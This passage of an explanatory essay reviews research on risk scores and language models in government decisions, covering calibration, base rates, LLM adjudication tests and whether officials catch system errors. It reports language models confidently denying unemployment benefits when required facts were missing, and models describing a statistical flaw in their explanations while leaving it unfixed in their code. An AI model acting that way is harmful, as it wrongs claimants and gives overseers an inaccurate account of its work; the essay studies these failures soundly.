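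Analysts now ask language models to write this kind of code, so Zhang and Coston tested whether the models spot the problem. Without a hint, six earlier models never corrected for it on the child welfare task, and five newer ones did so in 23 percent of attempts. In another 57 percent, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the instructions spelled out the goal, the assumption and the method, the models got it right at least 99 percent of the time. An agency's own analysts therefore need to understand the problem before they can safely delegate the work.

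### From a probability to a decision

Even a perfect probability does not tell an agency what to do. Suppose a system estimates that a claim is fraudulent with probability *p*, and the agency can stop the payment or leave it alone. Let *C1* be the cost of acting wrongly (stopping an honest person's benefit) and *C2* the cost of wrongly not acting (paying a fraudster). Stopping the payment costs (1 − *p*)*C1* on average, because that is the chance that the claimant is honest times the harm of the mistake. Leaving it alone costs *pC2*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*C1* < *pC2*, which rearranges to

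*p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*).

If stopping an honest person's benefit is nine times as bad as paying a fraudster, the agency should stop a benefit only when the probability of fraud is above 0.9. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. The calculation is the same as for the official who worries about blame, except that here the harm falls on claimants and the public.

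Records may help estimate the harm from each kind of mistake, such as how often people fall behind on rent after losing a benefit, or how much fraudsters typically take. But no dataset can show how many fraudsters a country should pay to spare one honest family a month without money. Two officials can agree on every probability and still want different thresholds for stopping payments because they care about different harms. Any system that decides by itself applies someone's choice of threshold, and whether that person is accountable to voters is a matter of political control.

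The formula also assumes that the score is a real probability. Researchers call a score *calibrated* if, among people given a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent do what was predicted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal justice tools report calibration.

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows why calibration matters. Its threshold for investigating a claim was a score of 0.56. More than half of the training cases were labeled as deserving investigation, compared with about 7 percent in ordinary work. Unless the city rescaled its scores, a claim that scored 0.56 in ordinary use would have had roughly a 9 percent chance or less of deserving investigation. By the formula, a threshold that low implies that missing a case is at least ten times as bad as investigating someone needlessly. The city may have believed this, but nobody could have inferred it from the 0.56 threshold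 alone.

### When the thing predicted is rare

A system can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, 1 percent of them fraudulent. Its system catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
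| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15 percent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5 percent of them produces more wrong flags than right ones. If 20 percent of claims were fraudulent and the system were unchanged, about 82 percent of its flags would be right. A tool that worked well on a group of suspicious claims may therefore fail when an agency applies it to all claims.

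Overall accuracy hides this. The system classifies about 95 percent of claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would be right 99 percent of the time.

Whether 15 percent is good enough depends on what the agency does with a flagged claim. If wrongly stopping an honest payment is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the agency would need 90 percent, so stopping payments on the flag alone would be indefensible. But calling everyone on the list makes sense if missing a fraud is nine times as bad as making a needless call, because the threshold is then 10 percent. To justify stopping payments automatically, the agency would have to cut false flags from 4,950 to 100 without missing any more fraud, which means wrongly flagging about one honest claim in a thousand instead of one in 20.

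### How predictable are people's lives?

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine.

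The best models explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well. Some of what happens to a family depends on events that haven't happened yet or that no survey covers, and a better algorithm can't make up for that missing information.

Language models bring general knowledge from their training, which could in principle improve predictions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this on one dataset about sentencing and reoffending. The model's predictions explained nothing beyond what the ordinary variables already explained. Criminal history usually predicts reoffending, but in this dataset it did not, so the model's general knowledge was of little use. One dataset can't settle whether language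 models improve such predictions, but this one gives no sign that they do.

Angelina Wang and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that using forecasts to decide about individuals has problems besides weak prediction. One is that a good forecast need not lead to a good decision. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing when a text message reminder would have prevented it. Another is that agencies often predict what they can measure instead of what they care about. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because spending reflected need differently in the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them.

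Officials are open to many of the same objections. A judge who jails someone as a flight risk is also making a forecast, usually without stating it or checking later whether it was right. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) therefore ask "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones", and they want agencies to answer case by case, judging digital algorithms against what officials actually achieve. This standard is fair, but the comparison should also include options that don't involve better prediction, such as sending the reminders or hiring more staff.

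*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares expanding capacity with improving prediction. Its *prediction-access ratio* divides the benefit of slightly more capacity by the benefit of slightly better prediction. Suppose a job centre can interview 500 people, and 150 of them turn out to be at serious risk of long-term unemployment. A better model would raise that to 165. Adding 100 interviews instead would find another 25 people at risk, even though the extra interviewees have lower scores. The ratio is 25 to 15, or about 1.7, so if the two improvements cost the same, the centre should pay for the interviews. If the model cost much less, it could be the better choice.

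### Language models as decision-makers

A language model can read the whole file rather than just the short list of facts that a scoring formula uses. It can also apply the law directly, so it could be considered for decisions that are not forecasts.

Models do very well when the rules are clear and the facts are complete. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on two parts of Britain's citizenship rules, the English language requirement and the Life in the UK test. The leading models got every case right on both. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, scored only 48.8 percent on the language rules, so an agency that chooses a cheaper model may get much less accurate results.

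*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared AI models with 61 US federal judges. An earlier experiment had asked the judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Only Kansas capped damages for pain and suffering. Half of the scenarios used a firm rule (apply the law of the place where the accident happened) and half used a looser standard (apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case). The judges reached the legally expected answer 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time.

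Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge, because a loose standard gives judges discretion, so some departures from the expected answer may be legitimate, and because judges sometimes bend the law to avoid an unjust result. *Judge AI* tested GPT-4o on an appeal in a war crimes case. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done, while 31 federal judges had favoured the sympathetic defendant. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

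This argument supports a weaker conclusion than Posner and Saran suggest. Students may be better than judges at applying precedent but worse at the rest of the job. The judges' departures from precedent also don't all seem wise. Three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction while giving reasons for upholding it, an error GPT-4o never made. In a routine benefit claim, where the legislature wants the same rule for everybody, strict rule-following may be what the agency needs.

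Language models are less certain to be consistent than a formula, however. Posner and Saran cite a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decided hypothetical legal disputes. Even on the setting meant to remove randomness, some models answered the same question inconsistently in up to half of the cases. Those models are old now, but an agency that expects a language model to eliminate noise should run each file through it several times and check whether the answers agree.

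AI models also do worse when a decision has several steps. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test using private insurance claims, six models were right 74 to 80 percent of the time about whether to pay, but right about both the decision and the amount only 48 to 73 percent of the time. Judging who needs help most may be even harder, because no rule determines the answer. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), language models ranked homeless households by need, and their rankings barely matched the official scores or the caseworkers' decisions.

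The most relevant test for welfare agencies is in *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its staff training guide, and wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits. In 56 percent of the questions, they left out a fact that the law requires, so the right answer was that nobody could decide the case yet. Adjudicators see cases with missing facts all the time, because claimants often don't know which facts matter and employers give vague accounts.

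Four AI systems with access to the statutes and the guide were right 84 to 90 percent of the time when the facts were complete. When a fact was missing, they identified the gap in only 15 percent of cases on average and issued a decision in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied the benefit in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a reason to disqualify the claimant.

Telling the models to withhold a decision when facts were missing had mixed results. GPT-5.2 spotted 90 percent of the gaps, up from 30 percent, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent because it also withheld decisions on claims it could have decided. Afane and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into three steps. The first lists everything the law requires, the second checks each item against the file, and the third reviews that check before the system may decide. This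 method was right 89 percent of the time on both kinds of case.

The researchers did not test human adjudicators on the same questions, so the results can't show who would have done better. They also removed the facts cleanly, whereas real files are full of conflicting and half-relevant statements. But with this method, an adjudicator handling an incomplete claim gets a list of missing facts to ask the claimant or employer about, instead of a confident denial to approve or reject.

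## Do officials notice when the system is wrong?

Risk scores and language models both make mistakes, and governments mostly rely on officials to catch them. Many laws and agency policies require a person to check a system's output or make the final decision. This protects people only if that person can tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers have tested this assumption in hundreds of experiments, and the results are mostly discouraging.

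### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a system makes on its own, another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that the official should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh other information.

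Green first argues that people cannot do the checking these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, reject good ones and often make the outcome worse when they step in.

Green also claims that requiring a human check makes flawed systems look safe. An agency can then adopt a system that it should have improved or abandoned, and the official who handled the case takes the blame when something goes wrong. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although his department had chosen the software. Green would put more weight on institutional oversight before an agency adopts a system.

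The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Green's examples show that agencies defend their systems by pointing to human oversight, but not that they would have dropped those systems without it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the phrase "human in the loop" gives false reassurance, but it doesn't measure whether the phrase changes what agencies buy or what the public accepts. The second claim also depends heavily on the first, because the reassurance would be largely deserved if officials did catch most errors.

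### Experiments with predictions

Green's first claim is mainly about automation bias, which means accepting a system's output without checking it enough. As a result, an official may act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system raised no alert.

In 2019, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores. They asked more than 500 people online to read short profiles of real defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Only some participants saw a risk score. The score made their estimates more accurate, but they would have done better by copying it. They could not judge how accurate the score or their own estimates were. The score also raised estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. In a second experiment, which added loan applications, Green and Chen tried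 several ways of presenting the score. Some improved accuracy, but none led people to rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

These participants were not judges, and they had little at stake. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that came closer to testing real officials. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted the prediction. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, which had 605 participants, those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told it came from an expert.

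The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It is worrying for a government that relies on human review to prevent discrimination, because reviewers are more likely to let through errors that match a prejudice.

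In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants didn't defer to the algorithm more than to the expert either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. So the evidence for selective adherence comes from the public, and officials may be able to avoid it, at least soon after a scandal.

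These results show that people trust an algorithm about as much as a human expert. People who trust both too much would produce the same results, so they don't show that people notice errors.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a system too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues named this *algorithm aversion*. In one experiment, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts of how well business students would do, and chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on human forecasts. Those who had watched the model outperform people were less likely to choose it than those who had not watched it. They forgave a person's mistakes more easily than the model's. In a later experiment, people became much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Officials may therefore use a score more if their agency lets them override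 it.

Distrust of automated systems can be as deadly as automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the computer system on the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew shot it down.

In 2025, Kahn and her colleagues tested for both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then got advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with a group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. When the AI advice was wrong and the correct answer was visible, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the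 time and the comparison group about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets switched almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that people in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably overstates aversion to the advice, because it counts every case in which someone did not switch to the correct advice. The number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer was already correct.

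People who are unsure of themselves tend to accept a system's answers even when they are wrong, while those who have seen it fail, or who think a question is too hard for it, tend to reject its answers even when they are right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when people judged a question difficult for a chatbot, they were much more likely to reject its answer, even when it was correct. Their judgments of difficulty poorly predicted when the chatbot was wrong.

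### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. In almost all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

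People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale called Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of results. But the combination did worse, by 0.23, than people or AI alone, whichever was better. When AI alone was better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. When people alone were better, adding AI improved on their results by 0.46.

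Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews cannot tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. This is awkward for governments, which often adopt a system because it performs better than their officials.

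Those experiments mostly used older types of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone, and the margins of error are too wide to say that the loss has grown. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the team checked only small samples of that work. Still, the two analyses reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

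The value of human review depends on the alternative. If the law requires an official to decide, giving that official a good tool will probably help. If the system could lawfully decide alone and is already more accurate than the official, adding human review may produce more errors.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to everyday benefits work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance instead of running a live chatbot, so they could set the accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

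Caseworkers got 49 percent right without the chatbot and 76 percent right with the best chatbots, which were at least 96 percent accurate. They would have done much better by accepting every suggestion from these chatbots, but their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04). They also followed good and bad chatbots about equally often.

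Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions on 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong answer attached. Accuracy was 38 percent without help, and a wrong suggestion lowered it by 18 percentage points. The harm was greatest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30 percent, so many caseworkers apparently gave up answers they would have got right alone.

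These results also show how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. On the hard questions, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 45 points and a wrong one lowered it by about nine, so a chatbot would help on average if it was right more than about one time in six. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by only ten points and a wrong one lowered it by 45, so a chatbot would have to be right more than 80 percent of the time. The second figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it makes sense that a system must be more accurate to improve the decisions of officials who already know more. Government eligibility workers usually know the food stamp rules better than these caseworkers did, so a chatbot would probably have to be more accurate to help them.

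*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern when groups of people used language models to answer almost 4,000 questions. On questions that a version of Claude Sonnet, one of the models, got wrong, the groups were right 37 percent of the time without help and 21 percent with it. The researchers did not randomly assign the assistance, so other differences may explain part of the drop. Overall accuracy barely changed, because assistance improved results where the model was right. On two sets of questions, when the model's first choice was wrong but the right answer appeared lower on its list, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 and 16 percent of the time.

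### Why better systems are harder to check

As systems improve, officials have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *s* the share of its errors that officials put right, and *h* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. As before, officials improve on the system only if more than half of their overrides are correct, which here means:

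*s*(1 − *a*) > *ha*.

Suppose officials fix half of all errors, which is better than most people managed in these experiments.

| System's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors officials fix | Correct outputs they can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 150 of 700 (21%) |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 900 (6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

A fairly careless reviewer can still improve the results of a system that is right 70 percent of the time. But if the system is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changes more than about one in 200 correct outputs will add more errors than they remove.

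People also tend to pay less attention when a system is rarely wrong. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. So the older results probably hold for today's better systems, and may even understate the problem. A better system can still lead to fewer wrong decisions overall because it makes so many fewer errors, but the human check adds less protection.

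There is little direct evidence from government offices on whether officials notice a system's errors. Most experiments use students, online workers or members of the public, who see errors far more often than an official using a good system would. Their task is different from that of an official, who might see one error a month rather than ten in an hour.

### What helps people catch errors?

Several of the policies that Green surveyed recommend explanations of the AI's output. But the 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI did together. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust the AI's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong.

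The 2026 analysis found that people improved more with AI when it gave an explanation, which seems to contradict this. But the analysis compared people using AI with people working alone. If the AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

Giving people evidence they can check looks more promising than giving them reasons to agree with the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct. Their accuracy improved significantly when they saw search results and the evidence found there, but not when they saw an AI model's verdict, reasoning or confidence. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who were reporting illegal online content and had to choose which law it broke. Some got a conventional explanation of the AI's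 answer, and others got "evaluative" help, which is designed to help people weigh the possible answers. When the AI was wrong, those who got evaluative help chose the right law 28 percentage points more often.

Agencies can also ask officials to record their own judgment before they see the system's. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas, and the West Point experiment used the same order. But this extra step removes much of the time saving that made agencies want the system.

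The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets, who learn about AI as part of their course, followed wrong advice less often than the public did. But they were not randomly assigned to that training, and the two groups took the test three years apart. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which Green cites, found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

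### Is the workload to blame?

One reply to Green is that people check badly because of how agencies design the job, and would do much better with more time and better tools. Some evidence supports this. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that people skip checks most when they have a lot to think about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

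Even without AI, officials can have too little time to check each case properly. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. At a court in Los Angeles, attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and a typical file is about 55 pages long. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited a sample of 92 requests and found six with defects serious enough to block the judgment, none of which the court had rejected.

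The researchers then gave similar cases to 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Students working without AI rejected eight of the 11 cases with serious defects. Since beginners did this well, the court's poor record probably has more to do with its working conditions than with its attorneys' ability, although the researchers did not test time and checklists separately.

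Other students used an assistant built on a language model, which recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the supporting passage from the file. These students were about five percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26 percent faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided. On six of the seven requirements, they did slightly better than the assistant alone, which people in most experiments don't manage, but the differences were too small for Worledge and colleagues to rule out chance.

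Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts it can solve the problem. He draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask the people it outperformed to supervise it. Judging whether a prediction is good can also be harder than making one.

This objection is much stronger for some decisions than for others. An attorney can compare a quoted payment date with the original document in seconds, even if finding the date unaided would have taken several minutes. A judge who is told that a defendant has a 30 percent risk of missing court has no document to check that figure against. The judge can check that the criminal record belongs to the right person, but can't assess the accuracy of the prediction until the outcomes for many defendants are known.

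## Do courts and child protection services decide better when officials can overrule a score?

In many American courts and counties, judges and child protection workers see a risk score before they decide. Researchers have tracked what happened to the defendants and children afterwards, so this evidence is closer to real government work than the laboratory experiments are. The results are mixed. Judges often depart from the recommendation, and their decisions are mostly no better for it, although in one Wisconsin county the judge did better than the tool. In child protection, two randomised trials found better results when workers could see a score and were free to ignore it.

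### Kentucky's bail reform

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the risk score they already received for each defendant. The law also added a recommendation not to require bail money from defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could overrule it.

The law professor Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the change, using more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson said, "Judges were going back to their prior ways."

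The number of people who left jail changed much less. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. Presumably, some of the people who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money anyway. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and new offences rose along with releases. The New York bail simulation had suggested that a court could jail fewer people without more missed court dates, but in that simulation the court always followed the algorithm. The new bail rules Stevenson studied were part of a wider criminal justice reform, so other changes may have affected the results.

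Giving judges a recommendation can have a different effect from giving them a score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separates the two using a change in Kentucky in June 2011, when judges began receiving recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones. Judges had the same scores before and after the change. Lenient bail decisions rose by 10 to 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones. Near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, this was an increase of about 50 percent, although another version of the paper gives 30 to 40 percent. The comparison assumes that bail decisions for the two groups would have changed in the same way without the recommendations.

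The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk, so better predictions can't explain the change. Albright's explanation is that when a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that designed it. The official who worries about mistaken overrides makes the same calculation, but here it made judges more lenient.

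Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. This was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it, perhaps because it protected them less from political criticism in racially mixed places. If every judge had followed every recommendation, defendants with the same score would have got the same bail decision. The judges' freedom to overrule therefore widened the racial gap in this case, apart from any bias in the score.

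### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to identify people convicted of non-violent crimes who could safely stay out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

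One reason was the defendants' age. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may agree with the prediction and still think a longer sentence would be unjust.

As in the New York bail study, a researcher who looks only at the predicted outcome will count this deliberate leniency as a mistake. The Virginia results also have a weakness, because comparisons over time assume that nothing else changed the gap between the sentences of high- and low-risk defendants during those years.

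### Which judges beat the algorithm?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges improve on an algorithm when they overrule it. They used data on pretrial decisions in a US city from October 2016 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

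The better judges seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. So the freedom to overrule the algorithm helped a few judges make better decisions but led most to make worse ones.

As in the New York study, the researchers dealt with selective labels by comparing lenient and strict judges, who received cases more or less at random. The result is still an inference, and it is weakest for defendants whom almost every judge jails. The study also measures judges by defendants' misconduct before trial, so some deliberate leniency, like that in Virginia, would count as a mistake.

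Judges' overrides can also depend on politics. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often but didn't improve how they used it.

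### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) as the first field experiment of its kind. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation that the defendant either pay cash bail or be released without paying after signing a promise to return.

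Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the recommendation did little to change the judge's decisions.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
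| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation moved roughly one decision in 18 into line with it, and the judge demanded cash bail almost equally often with or without it. The judge kept the effective final say in most cases, in the sense that a different recommendation would not have changed the outcome.

Researchers have a harder time measuring whether the recommendation helped. A judge can err by releasing someone without payment who then misses court, or by demanding cash from someone who would have come back anyway. Researchers can see only the first mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment solves much of this problem.

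Suppose a judge decides the cases of two groups of 1,000 defendants and sees recommendations for only one group. In each group, *Q* defendants would miss court if released without payment. Nobody knows *Q*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge demands cash from 250 people in each. In the group without recommendations, 100 of the released defendants miss court. The judge therefore demanded cash rightly from *Q* − 100 people and wrongly from the other 350 − *Q*. Adding the 100 who missed court gives 450 − *Q* mistakes. In the group with recommendations, only 90 released defendants miss court, and the same calculation gives 430 − *Q* mistakes. The recommendations prevented 20 mistakes, whatever *Q* is.

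In the trial, the tool's recommendation made no significant difference to the number of mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the tool deciding alone would have done significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. It would have demanded cash bail from about 36 percent of defendants. The judge had released many of them without payment, so the researchers could see that they caused no trouble. In another 8 percent of cases, the tool would have released someone from whom the judge demanded cash. How those defendants would have behaved without cash bail is unknown, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the tool could have achieved. They also tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it did worse too.

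Only one judge took part in the trial, and that judge may have been unusually good. The comparison also depends on the county's thresholds. The tool was harsher than the judge, and it might have made fewer mistakes with the same scores but a higher threshold for cash bail. Cash bail also differs from jail, since some defendants pay it and go home, while others stay in jail for unrelated reasons even though the judge required no money.

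### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see whether officials notice wrong scores in real work. When someone calls the county's child protection hotline, a worker decides whether to *screen in* the report, meaning send it for investigation. A tool scores each family from 1 to 20, and the county strongly encourages workers to screen in the highest-scoring cases. For a time, the tool miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

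In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova analysed these cases and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a recommendation to investigate. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that workers used their experience and outside information to select families with low scores for investigation. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) later confirmed that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, but less so when the fault had distorted the score.

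The hotline workers did much better than the caseworkers in the chatbot experiment, who followed good and bad chatbots about equally often. The hotline workers had an advantage because they could look up the correct records. A worker who has just read about a family's three earlier investigations has good reason to doubt a score of 2. If the fault had been in the weights the model gave to each fact, the records would have looked normal and workers might not have noticed.

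The study's weakest assumption is that the correctly calculated score was the right guide. It shows that workers relied less on distorted scores, but not that this protected more children. The tool's first version estimated both the chance that someone would report the family again and the chance that the county would remove the child from home. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it later dropped the prediction of new reports because a family could score high for reasons that had little to do with serious abuse or neglect. While the tool still included that prediction, a worker who ignored a correctly calculated score may sometimes have been right.

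The tool seems to have narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions and, among investigated families, in removals from home, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). This finding relies on the assumption that the gaps would otherwise have followed the same trends as those in the comparison cases. Two of the authors had worked for the county under contract.

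### The Colorado trial

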